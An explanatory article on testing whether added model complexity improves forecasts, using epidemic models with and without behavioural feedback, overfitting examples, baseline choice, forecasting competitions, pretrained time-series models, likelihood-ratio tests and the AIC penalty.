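# Testing whether added model complexity improves forecasts by fitting a complex model and a simple baseline to the same data

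## Two models, one dataset, and the problem of extra flexibility

Model comparison is the practice of fitting two or more mathematical models to the same observations and judging which describes or predicts them better. Economists, ecologists and epidemiologists often add a mechanism to a simple model and find that the new version follows past data more closely. The simple model is the baseline, and the new version, which has at least one extra parameter (a number estimated from the data), is the richer model. An extra parameter tends to improve the match with past data whether or not the mechanism exists, so the improvement alone is weak evidence for the mechanism.

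Epidemics are a good running example because the missing mechanism is easy to name. *Data-Driven Mathematical Modeling Approaches for COVID-19* (2023) plots China's cumulative cases against a model in which the disease always spreads at the same rate. The curve follows the cases well at first, then quickly departs from them. The survey attributes this to people cutting down their contacts after hearing about the outbreak. A forecaster therefore has an obvious reason to add human behaviour to the model, but must still test whether the addition improves the forecasts.

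### An epidemic model with and without behaviour

Compartmental models divide a population into groups and describe the daily flow of people from one group to the next. The SEIRD model has five groups: susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I), recovered (R) and dead (D). Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, write it like this:

dS/dt = −β(t)·S·I/N

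dE/dt = β(t)·S·I/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − (γ + δ)·I

dR/dt = γI

dD/dt = δI

Each left-hand side is the rate at which a group's size changes. N is the living population, so I/N is the chance that a randomly chosen contact is infectious. β(t) is the transmission rate on day t. Newly infected people spend an average of 1/σ days in the exposed group before becoming infectious. Infectious people leave their group by recovering at rate γ or dying at rate δ, so δI is the number of deaths per day.

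The baseline model holds the transmission rate constant, so β(t) = β0. The basic reproduction number R0 is then β0/(γ + δ). R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and behaviour has not changed.

The richer model adds behavioural feedback, a rule by which transmission falls as deaths rise and recovers as they fall:

β(t) = β0·exp(−ζδI)

The new parameter ζ (zeta) measures how strongly people respond to deaths. If ζ = 0, the exponential equals 1 every day and the complex model is identical to the baseline. If ζ = 0.05, the exponential multiplies transmission by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, when there are 10 deaths a day, and by exp(−2.5), or about 0.08, when there are 50.

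That one parameter changes what kinds of epidemic the equations can produce. With β0 = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 per day, R0 is about 4.95. In the baseline, infections then start to decline only when susceptible people become scarce, after roughly 80% of the population has caught the disease. With ζ = 0.05, about 32 deaths a day are enough to reduce transmission to one new infection per case, even while nearly everyone is still susceptible. The decline after the peak is slow because contacts resume as deaths fall. The baseline can't produce such a slow decline unless its other parameters change.

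Two models are nested when fixing one or more parameters of the richer model, often at zero, gives the simpler one. The pair above is nested, with ζ as the parameter to fix. *Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics* (2016) also contains a nested pair. In its richer model, transmission declines over time at a rate q, regardless of the death count, and setting q = 0 restores the classic model with constant transmission. The two behavioural rules are not nested in each other, because no value of ζ turns a response to deaths into a decline that depends only on time.

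### Why the richer model cannot fit worse

Fitting a model means searching for the parameter values that bring its curve closest to the data. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, describe the two common definitions of "closest." One of them, least squares, squares the gap between the model's value and the observed value on each day and adds up the squares. The best parameters give the smallest total.

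Maximum likelihood starts from an assumption about how observations scatter around the curve. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that the model gives to the observed data under those values. Suppose daily deaths follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and 22 people die on some day. A curve that passes through 20 on that day gives the count a probability of about 0.077, and a curve that passes through 30 gives it about 0.026. If the days scatter independently, the likelihood of the whole record is the product of such daily probabilities, and the best parameters are those that make the product largest. (When the scatter is normal, with the same variance every day, the two methods pick the same parameters.)

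Now let Q(θ, ζ) be the sum of squared errors for the epidemic model, where θ stands for all the parameters that the baseline and the richer model share. The baseline's best fit uses some setting θ*, and its error is Q(θ*, 0). The richer model's search runs over every combination of θ and ζ, and one of those combinations is θ* with ζ = 0. Its smallest error therefore cannot be larger than the baseline's:

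min over θ and ζ of Q(θ, ζ) ≤ min over θ of Q(θ, 0)

The same argument holds for likelihood, with a maximum in place of the minimum. It doesn't depend on whether people really cut their contacts. If the phase of the moon replaced the death count δI in the feedback rule, the model would still fit at least as well as the baseline. It would usually fit slightly better, because in noisy data some small adjustment nearly always removes a little error. A tie occurs only when the best allowed value of ζ is exactly zero, which happens if a negative value would fit best but the modeller forbids negative values.

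The richer of two nested models is guaranteed to fit at least as well as the simpler one only if both use the same data, the same measure of error, and the same permitted ranges for their shared parameters. The guarantee covers only each model's best setting, so the richer model's typical error over a range of plausible settings can still be larger. If software reports a worse best fit for the richer model under these conditions, the search stopped before finding that model's best setting.

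Regression, which fits an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables, has the same property. The textbook chapter *Model Evaluation and Selection* points out that adding even irrelevant variables can only lower the squared error and can raise R² as high as 1. R² is the usual measure of in-sample fit, which is how closely a model matches the data used to estimate its parameters.

### A useless parameter in five days of data

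An invented example shows how extra parameters can make forecasts worse. Suppose a disease kills a steady average of 20 people a day in a town, with random variation, and the first five days bring 19, 18, 21, 20 and 22 deaths. One forecaster fits a constant. A second suspects the disease is growing deadlier and adds a parameter for a fixed daily increase. It isn't, but the five counts happen to drift upwards, so least squares gives an increase of 0.8 deaths a day. A third forecaster fits a curve with five parameters, enough to pass through all five points. On day 6, 19 people die.

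| Model | Parameters | Squared error, days 1–5 | Forecast for day 6 | Miss on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Constant plus daily increase | 2 | 3.6 | 22.4 | 3.4 |
| Five-parameter curve | 5 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 30.0 |

The second forecaster's parameter removes almost two thirds of the in-sample error but more than triples the error in the next day's forecast. The five-parameter curve passes through every data point, but its forecast is absurd. Both models overfit. Their estimated parameters capture the accidents of one dataset, which do not recur, along with whatever is stable in it. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of an open forecasting textbook, warns that a model with enough parameters will always fit the data perfectly.

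Over many such five-day records, with independent variation of the same size each day, the constant's average squared error for day 6 is 1.2 times the variance of the daily noise. The trend's is 2.1 times that variance, and the five-parameter curve's is 252 times. The trend can still forecast better than the constant in individual cases, as it would have here if day 6 had brought 24 deaths.

These figures come from a standard decomposition, which Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses to separate two goals of modelling:

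expected squared forecast error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

The noise is the part of the error that nobody can forecast. Bias is the systematic error of a model with the wrong form, which would remain even after averaging over endless datasets. Estimation variance is the error that arises because the modeller has only one finite dataset, and another would have produced different parameter values. In the town with steady deaths, neither the constant nor the trend has any bias, since the trend model allows a slope of zero. The whole difference between their errors is estimation variance, which is 0.2 times the noise variance for the constant and 1.1 times for the trend. The trend's slope is uncertain, and forecasting beyond the end of the data magnifies that uncertainty. By day 10, the trend's average squared error is 6.1 times the noise variance, while the constant's is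 still 1.2 times.

This danger depends more directly on a model's flexibility, the range of different datasets it can fit well by adjusting its parameters, than on its number of parameters. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, separate flexibility from the number of meaningful components in a model, such as causes or mechanisms. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, has many theoretical components but makes such precise predictions that few possible measurements would agree with it. Likewise, a mechanism whose strength came from independent measurements would add a component to an epidemic model without adding much flexibility, whereas a free ζ adds both. Greater flexibility tends to worsen forecasts, but Dubova and colleagues also review evidence that some very complex models, with more parameters than data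 points, predict well despite noisy data, so a forecaster has to check each case. One way to check is with an information criterion, which combines in-sample fit with a penalty for flexibility.

### Better fit, better forecasts, real mechanism

Published comparisons often shift between three questions: whether the richer model fits the past better, whether it forecasts better, and whether its mechanism is real. When the models are nested, the richer one can always fit the past at least as well, so the useful question is how much better it fits. Testing whether it forecasts better requires observations that were not used in the fitting. Whether the mechanism is real depends on how people and pathogens behave, and a good forecast is relevant evidence but does not settle it.

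Better fit, better forecasts and a real mechanism do not always occur together. In the town with steady deaths, the added trend fitted better, forecast worse and corresponded to nothing. *Systematic biases in disease forecasting* (Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz) describes almost the opposite case. It compares a simple epidemic model with a version in which people reduce contacts as cases mount. The disease initially spread at nearly the same speed in both, but the final case counts were far lower with behaviour change. A forecaster with only the early weeks of data would therefore see little difference in fit between two models whose long-range forecasts differ enormously. When the simulated outbreak included behaviour change, the simple model kept forecasting badly even as new observations came in, while the behavioural one could correct its early errors. The added mechanism was real in that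 simulation, and it greatly affected forecasts long before it could have had much effect on fit.

A false mechanism can also forecast well, at least for a while. Suppose people see each other less as deaths rise, but a forecaster instead uses the rule in which transmission declines with the calendar. While deaths are rising, transmission falls under both rules, and the calendar rule may produce good forecasts. Once deaths fall and people go back to seeing each other, transmission recovers, but the calendar rule still predicts a decline. Some false theories stay useful for much longer. Shmueli's example is Ptolemaic astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

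The least intuitive combination is a mechanism that is real and still makes forecasts worse. It follows from the same decomposition. Leaving out a real effect introduces bias, and including it means estimating its strength, which adds variance. If the effect is small enough, the estimate costs more than the bias. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, work this out for a regression with two explanatory variables, one of which the forecaster might drop. Let T be the number of observations, b the true effect of the doubtful variable, v the noise variance and ρ the correlation between the two variables, each of which has variance 1. The strength of the effect relative to the information in the data is

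ψ² = T·b²·(1 − ρ²)/v

Statisticians call ψ the noncentrality. If the forecaster knows the next values of both variables, the expected squared errors for the next observation are approximately

with the variable: v·(1 + 3/T)

without it: v·(1 + ψ²/T)·(1 + 2/T)

The smaller model forecasts at least as well as the larger one when ψ² ≤ T/(T + 2), a threshold close to 1 for any reasonable amount of data.

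If b = 0.1, v = 1 and ρ = 0, the effect is real but weak. With 50 observations, ψ² is 0.5, and the true model's expected squared error is 1.060, against 1.050 for the smaller, false model. With 500 observations, ψ² is 5 and the order reverses, with 1.006 for the true model and 1.014 for the false one. The effect is the same size in both cases, but the larger sample lets the forecaster estimate it more precisely. The margins are only about 1% either way, so in a case like this a forecaster loses little by choosing the wrong model, and a small difference in forecast error is weak evidence about which model is true. The threshold is fairly robust. Castle and colleagues find that it still applies when the data contain sudden shifts, although keeping an irrelevant variable that itself shifts can make forecasts worse. In practice, nobody knows ψ², because it depends on the true effect.

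Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the smaller model in regression: noisy data, a weak effect, predictors that move together, few observations, or a left-out variable that varies over only a narrow range. The same trade-off applies to an epidemic model, though the exact threshold of 1 does not, because an epidemic model is not a linear regression. In a hypothetical small state where people respond to deaths with ζ = 0.05 but deaths never rise above three a day, the feedback multiplies transmission by about 0.86 at the peak, a modest reduction. Random variation in such small counts is more than half their average. A forecaster might therefore do better by setting ζ to zero, even though people there respond to each death as strongly as people anywhere else.

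## Choosing the baselines and fixing the rules before fitting

A forecaster can make a useless mechanism look good without changing its parameters, by choosing how to compare the models after seeing the results. Suppose two models are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning any one comparison. If the forecaster runs four independent comparisons, there is a 94% chance that the preferred model wins at least one, and the forecaster can report only that one. The chance is lower in practice because real comparisons overlap, and a model that forecasts deaths well two weeks ahead tends to do well at three weeks too. But even a modest project with three targets, three horizons, two scores and two start dates offers 36 comparisons to choose from.

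The remedy is to write the choices down before fitting. In *Foundation or Formula?*, a comparison of forecasting methods, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) froze a protocol before producing any forecast and logged every later departure from it. The protocol fixed the data, methods, error measures, statistical tests and five hypotheses. It included no rule for when a hypothesis counted as confirmed, so they had to judge that from the pattern of results. A forecaster who adds behavioural feedback to an epidemic model can avoid this by also writing down what would count as success, for instance beating every baseline at the main horizon.

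### What to decide before fitting

The target quantity should be chosen first, because daily deaths, weekly hospital admissions and cumulative cases can produce different winners. Cumulative counts make every model look more accurate. If 10,000 people have died and 200 more die next week, a forecast of 100 is wrong by half on weekly deaths but by only about 1% on the cumulative total. The level of detail should also be chosen before fitting, because it can greatly change a model's rank. In the M5 competition, whose teams forecast sales at the retailer Walmart, the runner-up had the best forecasts for whole states and product categories. For individual products it came 48th or 49th among the top 50 teams, according to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*.

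The horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches from the forecast origin, the date the available data end. It should match the forecast's use, such as two weeks if a hospital needs that long to arrange staff. Model rankings often change with the horizon. Ebrahim and El-Kotory found that one large neural network had no very bad failures at 12 steps ahead, but at 25 to 48 steps, the neural networks they ran forecast a decline in series that had levelled off and stayed flat.

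Two reasonable scores can also rank the same forecasts differently. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compares forecasting methods on 30 datasets. The methods include ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its past values and errors, and persistence, which assumes that the last observed value will continue. Among the four methods without pretraining, ARIMA was the most accurate on 11 datasets and persistence on only 7. Yet persistence had the lower average error, 1.41 against 1.64 on a common scale, because a few datasets with large errors dominate the average.

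The choice of score also determines whether a forecast is penalised for overconfidence. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found that some models with accurate central forecasts had badly misleading prediction intervals. For one model's half-hour forecasts of traffic, about nine in ten outcomes fell outside intervals that should have contained 80% of them. A score based only on the central forecast doesn't measure this failure, but the weighted interval score (WIS) does, because it rewards narrow intervals and penalises outcomes that fall outside them.

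The data window (the first and last dates used for fitting) can largely determine the result of an epidemic model comparison. Models with and without behavioural feedback give nearly the same results during early growth but differ sharply just after a peak. If a forecaster tries several windows and keeps the one with the largest gap between the models, that gap partly reflects when the window happens to start and end.

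Both models also need the same error model, the assumption about how observations scatter around the curve. Suppose a curve predicts 20 deaths on a day when 40 people die. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of 40 deaths is about 0.00003. Under a negative binomial distribution, which allows wider scatter, it is about 0.006 if the variance is 100. The second probability is about 200 times larger, although the curve is identical. If only the richer model allows the wider scatter, a single odd day can give it a large advantage in likelihood that has nothing to do with behaviour.

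A prior specifies, before fitting, which parameter values are plausible. Suppose the infectious period can vary between 3 and 14 days in the richer model, but the forecaster fixes it at 7 days in the baseline. Some of the richer model's gain may then come from letting the infectious period vary. This imbalance often arises late, when a forecaster notices that a parameter in the preferred model has reached the edge of its range and widens the range for that model but not for the baseline.

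The last decision is how much effort to give each model. A modeller may spend a month on the behavioural model, trying different response rules and restarting the search whenever it stalls, but only an afternoon on the baseline. The M5 results show how much picking the best attempt afterwards can matter. Each team had to commit to one set of forecasts, and 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the best simple benchmark. Counting each team's most accurate submission instead would have raised the figure to 12.2%. A fair protocol gives every model the same number of variants and search attempts, or uses an automatic procedure for all of them.

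### What each baseline tests

The persistence forecast contains no epidemiology, so a model that forecasts less accurately than persistence at a given horizon has shown no skill at that horizon, however well it fits the past. Persistence is harder to beat than it looks because it adapts rapidly, as Castle (2021) explains in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. Suppose a series varies around a constant mean with noise variance v, and the mean then jumps by an unforeseen amount d. A model that keeps forecasting the old mean has an expected squared error of v + d² on every later day. Persistence misses the jump once, but after that its expected squared error one day ahead is 2v, because the last observation and the next one both contain noise. If deaths jump from 20 to 30 a day with Poisson scatter, the expected squared error is then 130 for the old mean and 60 for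 persistence.

Persistence fails when a series grows exponentially, as Castle also notes. If deaths double every week, a persistence forecast two weeks ahead is a quarter of the true value. Almost any epidemic model would beat persistence during early growth, so doing so is weak evidence for behavioural feedback.

The best baseline for isolating a mechanism is the richer model with that mechanism switched off. For the behavioural model of the previous section, this means setting ζ, the strength of people's response to deaths, to zero and refitting everything else. Refitting is essential because the transmission rate β0 represents something different in each model. In the model with feedback, β0 is the rate before anyone changes their behaviour, while in the baseline it is a single constant for the whole period, including the weeks when people stayed at home.

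With the previous section's numbers, feedback holds deaths near 32 a day by reducing the transmission rate from 0.5 to about 0.1. If the forecaster sets ζ to zero but keeps β0 at 0.5, forecast deaths rise rapidly. A constant transmission rate refitted to recent weeks would be close to 0.1 and would predict roughly steady deaths. The behavioural model would easily beat the first baseline but might barely beat the second.

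The behavioural model may fit better than even a properly refitted constant transmission rate only because its feedback rule lets the curve bend. Transmission may have changed over time for reasons unrelated to deaths, such as school holidays or the weather. To test this, the forecaster can fit a flexible curve with no mechanism, for example by estimating a separate transmission rate for each week, with no rule linking it to deaths, and carrying the last week's rate forward into the forecast. If this curve forecasts as well as the behavioural model, the data give no specific support to a response to deaths.

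How good a model looks can depend on which of these baselines it is compared with. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, tested a behavioural epidemic model on three outbreaks. Their headline result is that, on an influenza outbreak at a boarding school, its error was 76% lower than that of a model combining a neural network with epidemic equations. Compared with the best alternative on the same outbreak, a neural network without epidemic equations, its error was 62% lower.

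Their results for COVID-19 in Illinois schools are more instructive. The behavioural model's root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, was 7.12. This was about two thirds lower than the 22.46 for an SEIR model with constant transmission, which has the same groups as SEIRD apart from a separate one for deaths. But an SEIR model with one crude behavioural rule, in which transmission drops once cases pass a threshold, had an RMSE of 6.93. The gap between 6.93 and 7.12 is far smaller than the variation between test periods, so the two were effectively tied. Allowing some response to cases helped a great deal in those schools, but the more elaborate response added nothing measurable, which a comparison with the constant-transmission model alone would not have revealed. Wang and colleagues did not include a persistence forecast, so their results don't show whether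 any of the models beat repeating the last value.

### How well simple methods have done

Simple baselines matter partly because serious models don't always beat them. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025) describes an assessment of 27 models that research groups and individuals submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of pandemic forecasts. Only about two thirds forecast deaths better than a naive baseline.

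Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, make the broadest case for simplicity, using 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. In one example, similar to the problem of an unnecessary parameter, researchers forecast television audiences for sporting events from 34 earlier programmes. Errors from a regression with one explanatory variable were 37% smaller than those from regressions with two or three variables fitted to the same data.

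The 27% is not an estimate of how much extra parameters increase error, because Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from their definition. One of the simple methods they count as a success is an election model with 27 equally weighted variables, whose error was 48% lower than that of the typical model it drew on. They also count averages of several forecasts as simple, which other contributors to the same journal issue dispute. They asked other forecasters for contrary evidence but added few of the suggested studies, typically because respondents had equated complexity with the number of variables. They rated the complexity of the methods themselves and describe their assessments as crude.

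Castle, commenting on a similar claim about influenza forecasts, objects that forecasters have no agreed definition of simple and complex models. She argues that methods do well when they adapt to sudden shifts, which complex models can also do. *Is there a Golden Rule?* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015) gives counterexamples to a companion article by Armstrong, Green and a colleague, which advises forecasters to be conservative. From 998 monthly series, the paper selects those on which the ranking of methods had stayed stable. On these, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than simpler methods such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. Fildes and Petropoulos still support testing every new method against a simple one.

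INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* summarises the M4 forecasting competition, which used 100,000 time series. Simple methods had done well in the three earlier M competitions, but sophisticated methods gained a significant edge in M4. Pure machine learning still did worse than standard statistical methods, and the article recommends hybrids and combinations of methods.

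In M5, the winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best simple benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Makridakis and colleagues note that the winners of M3 and M4 had improved on their benchmarks by less than 10%. But more than half of the M5 teams failed to beat persistence. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales but by only about 3% for individual products, whose sales are much noisier.

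M5 teams could learn from 42,840 related series covering more than five years. An epidemic modeller with four months of data from one state is in a situation much more like that of the 34 television programmes, where two extra variables made the forecasts worse. The competitions give that modeller a reason to try complex models, but not to expect them to beat simple ones.

### Large pretrained models as baselines

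Since M5, researchers have built time-series foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many series and then applied to a new one without refitting. These models often beat simple methods by wide margins. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three of them had lower overall errors than every listed statistical method on the same 97 tasks. Across the 30 datasets in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, the best pretrained model had an average error of 0.88, against 1.41 for persistence. Lag-Llama, an older pretrained model, did worse than persistence, with an average error of 1.53.

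The size of the margin depends on the series and the baseline. Michael and colleagues forecast Polish electricity use 12 hours ahead, and the best pretrained models had errors of about 4%, against 14% for ARIMA and 13% for a running average. Electricity use has a strong daily cycle, which a flat running average can't follow, and the paper describes no seasonal term in its ARIMA model. Repeating the value from the same hour the day before would have been a much stronger baseline. For a US stock-market fund, which has no such cycle, a random walk with a small drift had an error of 0.79% one day ahead, and the best pretrained model had 0.80%. Over a year of trading, the best pretrained model had an error of 8.34%, against 9.74% for the random walk.

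Another weakness of public benchmarks is that a pretrained model's training data may contain the test data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a survey of 401 datasets used to test such models. Only about 6% had never appeared in any of the models' training data. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and compared Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, with automatic versions of classical methods.

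Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods were consistently more accurate. At horizons up to 12 steps, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given type and length of series, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case. The classical methods did worst when the data covered only two seasonal cycles, too few for the automatic procedures to fit a seasonal pattern. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series generated by a seasonal ARIMA process. On 101 real economic series from after the models' documented training period, the accuracy of TimesFM-3 and the classical methods did not differ significantly.

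An epidemic modeller can use a pretrained forecasting model, such as TimesFM-3, as a flexible baseline with no epidemic mechanism. It needs no fitting, so the modeller has one less chance to neglect the baseline. Past COVID-19 waves are a poor test for TimesFM-3 because its training data include Google search trends to the end of 2022 and Wikipedia page views to late 2023, which cover public reactions to most of the pandemic. A clean comparison needs an outbreak that occurred after the training data end.

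### An unequal comparison in four US states

Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, report large gains from adding behaviour to forecasts of the first year of COVID-19. Their model multiplies a seasonal transmission rate β0(t) by the share of people who are not following social-distancing guidelines:

β(t) = β0(t)·(1 − x)

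Here x is the share who do follow them. It rises when following the guidelines pays better than ignoring them, and falls when it pays worse:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·[θ·(x·a₁ + (1 − x)·b₁) + (1 − θ)·(x·a₀ + (1 − x)·b₀)]

The variable θ equals 1 when nobody has the infection and falls to 0 when 5% of the population has it. The four constants are the payoff advantages of compliance. Constants a₁ and b₁ apply when infection is absent, and a₀ and b₀ apply when it is widespread. The a values are for encounters with people who comply, and the b values are for encounters with people who don't.

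Hong and colleagues estimated these four constants by least squares from infections that they reconstructed from hospital data. Their baseline is the same model with x fixed at zero, and they don't describe fitting it to the data. Its recovery rate, incubation time and share of infected people who go to hospital follow published estimates, but its summer and winter transmission rates for each state are what the paper calls "modeling choices", guided by climate and published reproduction numbers. Hong and colleagues also set the date of each state's winter peak. Both models share these values, so the comparison is between a model with four fitted parameters and one with none.

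With 120 days of training data, the median RMSEs were as follows, in units of 10⁻⁴ of the population:

| State | Horizon | With behaviour | Without behaviour | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 60 days | 9.83 | 14.82 | −34% |
| Texas | 90 days | 12.21 | 24.36 | −50% |
| Arizona | 60 days | 5.12 | 11.62 | −56% |
| Arizona | 90 days | 15.57 | 26.69 | −42% |
| California | 60 days | 3.92 | 7.46 | −47% |
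| California | 90 days | 11.23 | 16.30 | −31% |
| Colorado | 60 days | 2.69 | 2.84 | −5% |
| Colorado | 90 days | 4.28 | 4.02 | +6% |

An error of 5.12 × 10⁻⁴ means that the forecast typically missed by about five infected people per 10,000. The Arizona result at 60 days held when Hong and colleagues repeated the forecasts with many sampled values of the disease parameters. The middle half of the errors ran from 2.38 to 8.14 with behaviour in the model and from 10.83 to 12.14 without it.

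The baseline, however, assumes that people took no precautions during a year of stay-at-home orders. In Arizona, the chosen transmission rates imply that each case would infect between 1.7 and 3.7 people, depending on the season, if everyone were susceptible. The behavioural model can lower transmission just by keeping x above zero. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a better average transmission rate, which would not require people to respond to infections.

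A better baseline would hold x constant. If all four payoff constants are zero, the bracket in the equation for x vanishes and x stays at its starting value. A steady share of people then keep their distance whatever the epidemic does, which removes the feedback but keeps the precautions. A modeller could do this by multiplying β0(t) by one constant and fitting that constant to the same 120 days, with the same weights and the same sampled disease parameters. The modeller could instead refit the seasonal rates, but 120 days cover only a third of the yearly cycle, so the estimates would be poor.

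Refitting the baseline would test how much of the gain comes from calibration. If Arizona's baseline error at 60 days fell from 11.62 to nearly 5.12, most of the published improvement would have come from fitting the overall transmission rate to the data. If it stayed near 11.62, changes in transmission over time would matter, although government orders could have caused those changes as much as private caution. The second result is quite possible. Hong and colleagues report that the baseline predicted a rapid decline in Texas, Arizona and California and missed the resurgence that followed. One constant multiplier might not correct that error.

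At 90 days in Colorado, a baseline with no fitted parameters slightly outperformed a model with four. The difference of 0.26 is small compared with the spread of errors across sampled parameters, so the result is better called a tie. Hong and colleagues explain that seasonal transmission alone produced a later wave there. They also chose a larger seasonal swing for Colorado than for any other state, from 0.25 in summer to 0.70 in winter. A different choice might have changed the ranking, so a protocol should fix the values of shared parameters in advance and test a few alternatives.

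Such a protocol should also cover how the training window is chosen and how infections are estimated. Hong and colleagues started Colorado's training window at the beginning of the record because its first peak came early, so the shape of the curve influenced the choice of window. They also estimated each day's infections from hospital counts about nine days later. The estimates for the last training days therefore relied on hospital data from after the forecast origin, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Both models used the same estimates, so this doesn't obviously favour either, but it makes the task easier than a real-time forecast at the stated horizons.

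### Extra inputs that parameter counts miss

Equal numbers of fitted parameters do not guarantee an equal comparison, because one model may also have more data. Suppose a forecaster uses records of phone movements to let transmission follow mobility:

β(t) = β0·exp(κ·m(t))

Here m(t) is the change in mobility on day t and κ (kappa) measures its effect. This model has one more parameter than the baseline, as does the model in which people respond to deaths. But over 120 days it also uses 120 measurements that the baseline lacks. If it forecasts better, the reason may be that phone records show changes in contacts early, regardless of what people are responding to.

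The forecaster can separate the two by giving the same mobility series to a baseline without epidemic equations, such as an ARIMA model with mobility as an explanatory variable. Comparing the epidemic model with and without mobility also helps, because it measures what mobility adds. In either case, the forecaster must decide how to treat mobility after the forecast origin. They may hold it at its last value or forecast it, but they may not use values recorded later, because nobody could have known them at the time.

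Such inputs can account for much of a model's performance. Wang and colleagues gave their behavioural model a measure of how strict government policies were. Without any policy signal, its forecast error was 116% higher than with hand-coded policies. The M5 organisers supplied prices, promotions and special events, but the exponential smoothing benchmark used only past sales, so better forecasting methods may not explain all of the winner's 22.4% advantage. *t0* (2026) reports that its pretrained model, which accepts additional series, had its largest margins on tasks that supplied them.

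Sometimes the simpler methods get the extra information. Ebrahim and El-Kotory gave the classical methods the true length of the seasonal cycle but gave TimesFM-3 only the raw series, because an analyst usually knows that data are monthly. They also examined what happened when the classical methods relied on a test for seasonality instead.

More information doesn't always improve a forecast. Google Flu Trends used web searches to predict doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and Castle accepts the evidence that it did worse than repeating the previous week's official figure. She attributes this to a failure to adapt when the data shifted, and cites other work in which search data helped predict influenza.

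## Comparing fits with a penalty for extra parameters

In this invented example, a forecaster fits the baseline and the behavioural model to the same 20 weekly death counts. The baseline has three parameters: the transmission rate, the number of people infectious at the start, and the scatter of the counts around the curve. The behavioural model adds ζ, the strength of people's response to deaths. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood ℓ, the natural logarithm of the likelihood. The best fits give ℓ = −112.0 for the baseline and ℓ = −108.5 for the behavioural model, so the observed deaths are about 33 times (e^3.5) more probable under the behavioural model.

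The complex model was bound to fit at least as well as the baseline, so the forecaster needs to know how much of the 3.5 improvement in fit a useless parameter would have produced by chance.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test compares two nested models with the statistic

λ = 2·(ℓ of the richer model − ℓ of the baseline) = 2 × 3.5 = 7.0

The likelihood-ratio test gives only the probability that λ would be at least this large if ζ were zero. Under that assumption, Wilks' theorem implies that λ follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each parameter tested. With one degree of freedom, this is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The probability of 7.0 or more is 0.008, so if people did not respond to deaths, a gain at least this large would occur in about one dataset in 120.

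The theorem requires a smooth likelihood, parameters that the data can identify, and a true value inside the permitted range rather than at its edge (Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin, 2025, *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic*). The behavioural model violates the last condition because ζ cannot be negative, so the p-value of 0.008 will need correcting.

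Even a correct p-value doesn't show whether the forecaster should use the richer model. With enough data, a response too weak to matter would still give a tiny p-value. The test also can't compare models that aren't nested, such as the behavioural model and the one with the calendar rule. Forecasters can use information criteria both to decide whether to use the richer model and to compare non-nested models.

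### What a useless parameter gains and loses

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed the best-known criterion in the early 1970s. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

where k is the number of estimated parameters. Lower is better. The penalty of 2 per parameter looks arbitrary, but it follows from a short argument about a parameter that does nothing.

Suppose ζ is zero in reality, and ignore for now the rule that it can't be negative. Because the data are noisy, the best-fitting value, ζ̂, will miss zero by a little. Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola. Call its curvature J. The sharper the peak, the more precisely the data determine ζ, and in a large sample ζ̂ varies around zero with variance 1/J. Moving from zero to ζ̂ therefore raises the in-sample log-likelihood by

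J·ζ̂²/2 = z²/2

where z is a standard normal variable. The average of z² is 1, so a useless parameter gains 0.5 on average.

Over many new datasets of the same size from the same process, the average log-likelihood peaks at the parameter's true value, zero, and has the same curvature, J, as in the original data. Using the original ζ̂ instead of zero lowers this average by J·ζ̂²/2, which is z²/2 again. The expected loss on new data is as large as the gain on the original data, so the useless parameters that improve the original fit the most also worsen the expected fit to new data the most.

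The in-sample log-likelihood thus overestimates out-of-sample fit by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for each parameter. Subtracting k, the number of parameters, corrects this, and multiplying the result by −2, by convention, gives the AIC. The same argument applies to useful parameters, with their true values in place of zero.

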